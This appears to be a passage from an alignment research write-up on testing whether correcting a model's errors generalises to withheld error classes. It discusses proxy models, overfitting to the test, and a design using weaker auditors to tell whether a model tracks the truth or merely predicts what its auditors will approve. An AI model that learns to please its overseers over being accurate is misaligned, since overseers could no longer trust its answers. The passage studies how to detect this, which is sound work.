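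Using smaller models can reduce the compute needed for the first rounds. Clymer and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model's pattern of successes and failures had a correlation of 0.90 with LLaMA-30B's. The models they compared were all within about a factor of ten in size, so the final test still has to use the model the developers plan to deploy.

#### What a pass would show

If transfer is above 80 percent for every withheld class and in both styles of prompt, the developers would have good evidence that their corrections changed something more general than the behaviours they corrected. They could reasonably expect improvement on other errors of a similar kind, in that model and with that training method. But if correcting mistakes about medicines doesn't even help with supplements, they shouldn't expect it to help with a more distant subject such as tax law.

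A pass becomes less convincing each time the developers change their method and try again, because they are choosing methods that suit those six classes. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by holding out GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks while developing their methods. An auditor could likewise keep one or two classes secret from the training team until the end.

Passing the test also doesn't show whether a model has learned to track what is good or to predict the auditors' judgments. The withheld classes have to be errors that someone can recognise, or nobody could score the test. A model that predicts that careful auditors would mark down praise for a bad poem will stop praising bad poems, even if no auditor ever corrected a rating of one.

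Developers can partly separate these two explanations by using weaker auditors than they have available. Lay auditors could correct the medical ratings using an interaction table with a few outdated entries, while specialists who know about those entries write the test questions and take no part in the audit. Before training, the developers would confirm that the model can answer those questions correctly. If it later gives the outdated answers, including on drugs that never came up in the audit, it has learned to follow the table over the correct answers it could give before. If it answers correctly, that is evidence that it is more accurate than the auditors, but the test can't show accuracy beyond that of the specialists who wrote it.
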